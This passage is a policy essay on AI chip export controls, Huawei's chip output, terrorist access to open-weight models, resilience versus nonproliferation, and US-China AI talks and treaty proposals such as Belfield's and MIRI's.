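Amodei went further at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. He said of the plan to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He ended the sentence with a jibe about boasting that Boeing had made the casings, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026). Nvidia had agreed two months earlier to invest in Anthropic.

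Huang called the comparison "lunacy" in a podcast interview, NDTV's *'Lunacy'* reported in April. He said China already had plenty of the kind of computing power Anthropic had used to train Mythos. He later told a Stanford class that the analogy was "stupid", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He said that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs, and that he recommends them to his family but would not recommend an atomic bomb to them.

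Huang is right that Amodei's comparison is poor, although most of that billion presumably own gaming cards, which are not what Amodei wants to keep from China. Unlike North Korea, China is a great power that already has advanced AI, so selling it H200s is more like selling a rival better aircraft engines than like arming a new nuclear state. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, compare chips to uranium because they want to keep chips from terrorists.

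### What Chinese buyers want and what Beijing allows

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Chinese demand appeared strong, but about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them into the mainland. An eight-chip H200 server sold in China for about $900,000 in late October, roughly three times the price a year earlier (Sen, *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*). Chinese companies had also ordered about 6 million units of a weaker Nvidia chip, worth some $70 billion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips* (2026).

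Chinese companies want American chips, but their government is holding them back. This weakens the theory that sales create dependence, because Beijing can foresee the dependence and block it. Critics of the controls can reply that the controls taught Beijing to distrust American suppliers. That is probably true, but China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, long before Washington restricted AI chips.

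The cost to American companies is hard to measure while Nvidia can sell everything it makes. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on rented chips might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, said the rule would have no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). If she is right, the controls cost Nvidia little until supply catches up with demand, after which they would reduce its total sales.

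### How far Huawei has come

Huawei has gained customers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected to earn $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, adapted to Huawei's chips, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba approached Huawei about new orders (The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips*, 2026).

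On 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve a newer model, V4.1 Flash, to large numbers of users on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The median wait for a response to begin was 277 milliseconds on the Huawei chips, against 205 on an unnamed competitor's. But at the same prices, each Huawei chip earned about 37% as much per hour as the competitor's, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. DeepSeek did not disclose what either chip costs to buy or run, so the Huawei chip could still be good value. The figures are for running a model, which is easier to move to a new chip than training one.

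Production is a much bigger problem for Huawei than demand. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so Huawei's total computing power comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's own supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11%.

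The same shortage limits China's data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the site could use, and estimated the chips from Huawei's sales. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. At the 40% of top speed assumed for the 758-chip example, Horinger would need about a year for a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and Colossus 2 would need less than a month.

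Supporters of controls take these figures as a reason not to sell. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. China still relies on American designs. An Institute for Progress study, reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, estimated in October that Chinese companies had access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, counting smuggled and rented chips. The study projected that American designs would provide about 65% of the total in 2027.

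| Quantity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site, August 2026 | 81,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Colossus 2, implied by the 7% figure | about 1.2 million |
| Computing power available to China, October 2026 | 4.6 million |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |

The H200s in Hong Kong alone equal about two-thirds of what Huawei will make in the year. Beijing is giving up a lot for independence, and Huawei can't quickly use its extra revenue to buy the memory or advanced manufacturing equipment it lacks, because Washington restricts both. Milton Mueller argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the controls are building the rival Washington fears. That may be true in the 2030s, but there is little sign of it in Huawei's output so far.

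### What the trade dispute means for terrorists

The United States' huge lead in chips has given it a modest lead in models. The Institute for Progress study estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's computing power for training, but that the best Chinese models are only six and a half months behind, partly because of distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and to American models' answers. A longer lag would also delay terrorists who rely on Chinese open-weight models.

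Amodei's newer argument for keeping the lead as large as possible is that it would let American companies slow down and work on safety without China overtaking them. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

Huawei's weakness does not protect anyone from a small group, which would need only a few chips. One version of Huawei's current chip has 128 gigabytes of memory, so eleven could barely hold the weights of Kimi K3, and sixteen would run it slowly. Huawei's output for 2026 is enough for more than 90,000 such sets, and American officials have much less say over where the chips go. DeepSeek's published software also makes them easier for anyone to use.

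*‘You don’t make Uncrustables’* (Gioino, 2026) describes a CNBC report that a Chinese satellite company used 16 Nvidia A800s to train a model that finds aircraft, ships and military targets in satellite images. The *Financial Times* reported, citing leaked records, that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had bought one of the company's satellites and used it to watch American bases before and after Iranian strikes in March 2026. China's Foreign Ministry calls that report untrue. The evidence ties Iran more closely to the satellite than to the model, and the company may have bought the chips before the United States restricted them in 2023. Asked about Nvidia's customers, Huang told senators it was "nearly impossible" for a chip company to know its end users. If so, neither free trade nor a licence for the first buyer would have prevented this use of the chips.

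Congress is nevertheless moving towards stricter controls. At the same hearing, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, demanded that advanced chips stop reaching China (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Neither senator's opening statement mentioned terrorists.

### The power to decide who computes

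Some people who accept ordinary export controls fear stronger ones. A government can control uranium without monitoring people who use electricity, because it only has to watch the mines, enrichment plants and reactors. AI chips are themselves the general-purpose product, so to find out whether someone is using them dangerously, officials have to examine the computing or the customers, most of whom are doing something harmless.

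How intrusive the controls are depends mainly on the threshold. A rule that starts at 758 chips affects a fairly small number of data centres, but one that starts at 16, to reach small terrorist groups, would put many ordinary organisations under supervision. The government running such a system could also cut off a newspaper or an opposition party. Leaders in a country whose democracy was already weakening might use that power to stay in office. A control strict enough to work against terrorists would therefore be far more dangerous to everyone else than the present rules on China.

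Officials already have a lot of discretion, as Lutnick's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. The government also takes a 25% fee on the H200 sales it licenses, which gives it a financial interest in them. Warren suggested at the hearing that Huang's political donations helped explain why the administration had let Nvidia sell to China. Her accusation is unproven, but any system of valuable licences gives companies a reason to lobby in that way.

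Companies can also gain from restrictions. Mueller says that leading American AI companies want protection from foreign competitors. That possible motive is a reason to check Anthropic's claims, just as Nvidia's revenue is a reason to check Huang's.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also object on security grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. If restrictions leave only a few developers, thousands of products will depend on the same models, and one flaw will affect all of them. They compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would also lose the access they need to study how the models fail.

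In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest three signs that a government measure is extraordinary and needs a stronger justification: it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They regard chip export controls as a modest measure. Lutnick's order shows all three signs. A ban on publishing virologist-level weights would still be precautionary and burden developers rather than attackers, but it would at least have democratic consent if Congress passed it after open debate.

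Hendrycks and colleagues can fairly say that their proposal is narrower than the one these critics fear, because it leaves most open-weight models alone and favours liability over licences for developers. They could add that a successful attack would itself threaten civil liberties, since frightened governments adopt emergency powers. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves cite the growth of FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. But they also ask anyone who wants restrictions to say where the restrictions would stop, and the strategy does not specify the smallest number of chips its register would cover.

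### Resilience as an alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject nonproliferation and concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main objection is that nonproliferation is brittle. It fails once someone leaks the weights or finds a much cheaper way to train a model, leaving a country that relied on it with few other defences. Resilience spreads defences across many organisations, so that software companies fix flaws, hospitals test their networks, and DNA suppliers check their orders, whichever model an attacker is using.

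This alternative works only if defenders can keep up with attackers, which premise 2 denies for biology and infrastructure.

For software, history supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of strange inputs to make it crash, have long found flaws faster than any person could. Anyone can download a fuzzer, yet fuzzers have become mainly a tool for defenders, who know their own systems better and can run the tests before releasing a product. Mozilla's work on Firefox with the Claude models fits this pattern.

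Repairing a flaw takes longer than finding it, though, as the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing discovered. A simple sum gives the danger period for a flaw that attackers and defenders can both find:

time exposed = time to repair − defenders' head start

A browser maker that repairs a flaw in a week is safe if defenders get the model more than a week early, but a power company that takes two years is still exposed for 17 months after a seven-month head start. Extending the head start by a month reduces that exposure as much as speeding up repairs by a month, so it makes sense to do whichever is cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about infrastructure less than their language suggests, since they accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk and that limiting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run.

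### Why biology is harder

A head start is less useful in biology, because nobody can begin developing a vaccine until an outbreak reveals the pathogen. An international effort since 2021 has aimed to have vaccines ready within 100 days, compared with about 11 months for Covid-19, but even 100 days is a long time in a fast epidemic. Extra months before an attack help only with general preparations, such as building vaccine factories and watching for unusual infections. The United States has cut back some of this preparation. In August 2025 its health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the fastest type to design.

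Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker still has to get materials and equipment and do skilled laboratory work. Defences at those stages work whether or not a model gave advice, so they don't consider bioterrorism an AI risk in particular. This is a good argument for the defences, but it neglects the number of attackers. Suppose that screening catches 97% of dangerous DNA orders and that each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

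1 − 0.97<sup>n</sup>

If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 26% for ten attempts and 95% for a hundred. If AI greatly increased the number of capable people who try, defences that are adequate now would no longer be enough. Experiments so far have not established whether it will.

Screening can also fall behind. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers improved it, but it still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work. Fixing software is much faster than making a vaccine, which suggests that some biological defences can be quick. Defence is slowest after a release, which is the strongest reason to stop attacks earlier.

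Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have done little to build resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. The American government is bad at all of these, whereas a minister can restrict a company with one order. For example, President Trump told officials in May 2025 to replace the federal rules on DNA screening within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Because resilience depends on a competent government, it may be no less brittle than a policy that depends on a few companies obeying.

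### Where the two policies conflict

The main disagreement is over who should be allowed to have capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor would promote open releases and competition so that defenders everywhere have good tools, but they would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Hendrycks and colleagues would withhold the most dangerous models. Removing hacking knowledge from a model's training data also makes the model less useful to a hospital that wants to test its own network. No compromise can give every small defender the full model and keep it from every attacker, but a supervised tool such as Claude Security can give defenders part of the benefit.

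Many other measures fit both policies. Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to adopt AI. None of these requires anyone to publish a dangerous model. A short period of restricted access can also improve resilience if defenders use it to make repairs, as Glasswing's partners did.

In biology, the two sides want some of the same controls on physical goods. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which are traditional forms of weapons control. A government could tighten both without deciding whether to control AI chips in the same way.

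## International proposals and what states have agreed

A ban on publishing dangerous weights fails if one capable country stays out. American chip controls will also become less effective as China makes more of its own chips. The strategy therefore depends on premise 6, that rival great powers share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors and will act on it. The United States and China discussed AI at three summits in 2026. By early December they had agreed to hold talks and to warn each other of incidents, but had announced no joint measure to keep chips or models from anyone.

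### From Beijing to Shenzhen

On 14 May, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for AI. He said the purpose was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu 2026). AsiaOne reported that American officials feared criminals or terrorists would use Anthropic's Mythos to disrupt the financial system. Bessent also said that China was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead.

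Five days later, China gave a much narrower account. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) does not report him mentioning a protocol or non-state actors. Guo confirmed only the dialogue, although TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* treats his remarks as confirmation of Bessent's.

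Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September, four days before Xi Jinping was due at the White House. Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He said they would next define shared protocols on several threats, including cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. So the two sides had not yet written the protocol that Bessent had announced four months earlier. Greer said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing has wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than any other issue, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

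The September summit between the United States and China produced two agreements on AI that both governments confirmed in nearly the same words. One set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, which will next meet in November, and the other set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and neither passage mentions terrorists, chips or model weights. The Greek technology site InfoCom points out that the governments did not define which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other.

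In China's record of the talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). This is the closest Xi has come to Bessent's statement in May, though "misuse" could mean anything from bioterrorism to fraud. Trump was less keen, telling reporters that the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

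Bessent said on 10 November that he expected participants at the next meeting, in Shenzhen, to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

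After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent highlighted an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement does not concern rogue actors. He also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers were already using, was for American companies to stay ahead (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's account includes Xi's calls for closer communication on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but omits the specific military commitment, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026).

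| Subject | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol against non-state actors | Announced in May; still a "next step" in September | None in May; "misuse and abuse" in September |
| Regular dialogue on AI | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed, details undefined | Agreed, details undefined |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Agreed in November, according to Bessent | AI must stay under human control |
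| Chip export controls | Kept out of the September talks, then tightened | Opposed |

### What cooperation would cost

Chinese specialists accept the reasoning behind premise 6. A text on the website of Tsinghua University's CISS, a security institute in Beijing, warns that small groups might gain biological capabilities once limited to advanced state laboratories, and argues that neither China nor the United States would benefit. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina also worries about non-state actors, but calls a sweeping agreement with the United States "unrealistic". She recommends narrow cooperation, such as exchanges on how to test models and joint exercises for AI emergencies.

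China could do most against terrorists by stopping its companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models, since downloading them is a terrorist's easiest route. But open models win Chinese companies users abroad and fit Beijing's diplomacy. In 2025 Xi proposed a world AI organisation that would make the technology a "public good for the international community" (Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). The obvious US offer in return is chips, which the United States has refused to discuss. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher, told AFP in May that discussing chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. Leaving them out probably did, but it also left the negotiators with little to trade.

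Great powers have made sacrifices for nonproliferation before. In the early 1960s, the United States planned a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. The Soviet Union would not accept a nonproliferation treaty that allowed the fleet, and the United States eventually dropped the plan. Both governments cared more about limiting the number of nuclear states than about the fleet. Neither the United States nor China has yet made a comparable sacrifice over AI.

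A more encouraging example from the September summit concerns drugs. The American statement welcomed China's decision to put export controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl. The controls were meant to keep the chemicals from criminal gangs, most of whose victims are in North America. The United States had applied years of pressure, including tariffs, to get that kind of help. This suggests that China will control a dangerous input for a rival's benefit if it gets something in return.

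The incident channel could also help with rogue actors by preventing misattribution. If terrorists used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American power grid, the Chinese state might appear responsible. A quick denial, with evidence, might prevent retaliation against the wrong party. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing arrangement based partly on the two countries' agreement on military safety at sea. They argue that such talks last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. However, the maritime talks proved vulnerable to political disputes. China suspended them in 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed only in 2024.

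The channel does not stop a group from getting a model. It may still be a first step, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later.

### Chips in return for safeguards

Haydn Belfield's 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* likens AI training to uranium enrichment and proposes a three-stage Secure Chips Agreement. Each member country would first regulate its own frontier developers, for example by requiring risk assessments and reports from data centres. A new international agency would then check that the country's rules met a common standard and that officials enforced them. Finally, the countries that control the supply of advanced chips would sell them only to countries the agency had certified.

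Countries would join to get access to chips, so the agreement does not depend on goodwill. A government that wanted 100,000 chips for its hospitals and universities would have a strong reason to pass the required laws. The United States has already tried something similar on its own, offering larger chip quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule and, later, more lenient treatment for the United Arab Emirates. Belfield's version would replace the US government's judgement with a published standard, which other countries might find easier to accept.

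The agreement would add to existing sanctions on small pariah states such as North Korea by giving every member a reason to stop resale, since a member that let chips leak there could lose its own supply. The agreement would do less about a terrorist group inside a member country, because certification covers developers and data centres, and such a group needs only a couple of servers. It would help indirectly if the common standard banned publishing the weights of virologist-level models, because every country that wanted chips would then have to enforce the ban.

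The agreement also requires suppliers to keep imposing the same conditions. The United States and its allies could run it without China for now, since Huawei still produces so few chips. If Huawei later has chips to spare and sells them without conditions, governments that dislike inspections can buy those instead. China would therefore have to join as a supplier for the agreement to last, but it has little reason to enforce rules that deny it the best chips.

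### A halt to larger models

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) makes a stricter proposal. MIRI mainly fears that developers will lose control of a superintelligent system, and its secondary concern is misuse by terrorists. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops the training of more capable models but lets people keep using existing ones.

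Members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 took in 2023, and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. To enforce this, they would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared data centres, where inspectors could count the chips and check what they were doing. The two limits fit together. At the speed assumed for the 758-chip example, 16 H100s perform about

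989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 16 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second

and would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone who broke the limit in a reasonable time would need a cluster large enough for the coalition to look for.

The limit is far lower than the American threshold of 758 chips, but a rogue actor could stay within it and still run Kimi K3, one of the largest models already published. Sixteen H200s can run the model, and they have the same computing power as 16 H100s but more memory. Even the most drastic treaty proposed would therefore help mainly by preventing new models. If nobody trained a more capable model, nobody could publish or steal one, and defenders would have years to prepare for the existing models.

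Better algorithms would gradually make a fixed limit on training compute less effective. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in four years will achieve what takes about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> today. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient, and such research is much harder to monitor than chips.

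Satellites can find a large data centre, and inspectors can then compare the chips inside with the manufacturer's sales records. Research, however, may leave almost no physical trace. The largest experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, which one H100 chip can do in 42 minutes.

Inspectors would have to watch people instead. They could track where leading researchers work, interview them, and protect and reward anyone who reports a secret project. These methods are better at finding a programme with hundreds of staff than a few colleagues with a good idea. They are also intrusive, and a government could use them to question scientists about unrelated matters. The draft could still work if inspectors missed some research, because a new method is of limited use to a country that can't secretly assemble the chips for a large training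 run. However, each discovery they missed would reduce the number of chips a cheat needs.

MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and in Shenzhen he told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed any international regulation of the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine. China sounds more favourable. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", but he did not propose a halt (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). China also gives up less by asking for rules because it is behind.

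### Countries that make neither chips nor frontier models

Most governments would join any of these arrangements as customers. Woodward and Rogoyski stress how exposed customers are to decisions like the American order of June 2026, which cut users in allied countries off from Anthropic's best models. In November, the United States also put new licence requirements on chip imports by Brazil, Malaysia and three other countries.

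Rivalry between the United States and China gives other countries some protection against being cut off from AI, because a country that loses an American model can download a Chinese one. If the two governments agreed on whom to supply and which weights to withhold, terrorists would have fewer sources of chips and models, but so would legitimate users such as Kenya's health ministry. Such cooperation, which premise 6 predicts, would therefore make other countries both safer and more dependent on the two producers.

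Leaders in Asia, Africa and Latin America have mostly asked for more access to AI. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told a Paris summit in February 2025 that governing AI also meant making it available to all, especially in the Global South, where computing power and money are scarcest. At a meeting in Kigali that April, African governments backed a plan for a $60 billion AI fund. President Lula of Brazil told the BRICS group of emerging economies in July 2025 that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. These leaders would presumably want to know what their countries would get in return for accepting controls.

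Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections got a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every country eventually found these terms acceptable and joined.

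The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also left grievances that an AI treaty could easily repeat. The nuclear powers still have their weapons. After India's test in 1974, supplier countries tightened their export rules without asking the buyers, many of whom thought this broke the treaty's promise of peaceful technology. India never signed the treaty, and its future foreign minister Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. Ten years later the suppliers exempted India from their main restrictions, largely because the United States wanted a closer partnership with it. Members that had given up the bomb could see that a country outside the treaty had been allowed both weapons and nuclear trade.

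An equivalent bargain for AI would have to promise countries either chips or the use of good models hosted abroad. A country that owns chips can run any model it likes, and a terrorist sympathiser could copy a model from its data centre. Hosted access better protects models from terrorists, but dependent countries have more reason to distrust it because a foreign government can cut it off at short notice.

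Nuclear suppliers have a partial remedy for this kind of distrust. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. A country that has accepted inspections can buy reactor fuel from it if its usual supplier cuts it off for political reasons. Governments could similarly pay for a shared data centre outside the United States and China, running models that no single government could withdraw. Unlike the uranium, the data centre's chips would need replacing every few years. They would also have to work without permission from their maker, because if the United States built renewable licences into its chips to stop smuggling, it could switch off the data centre too.
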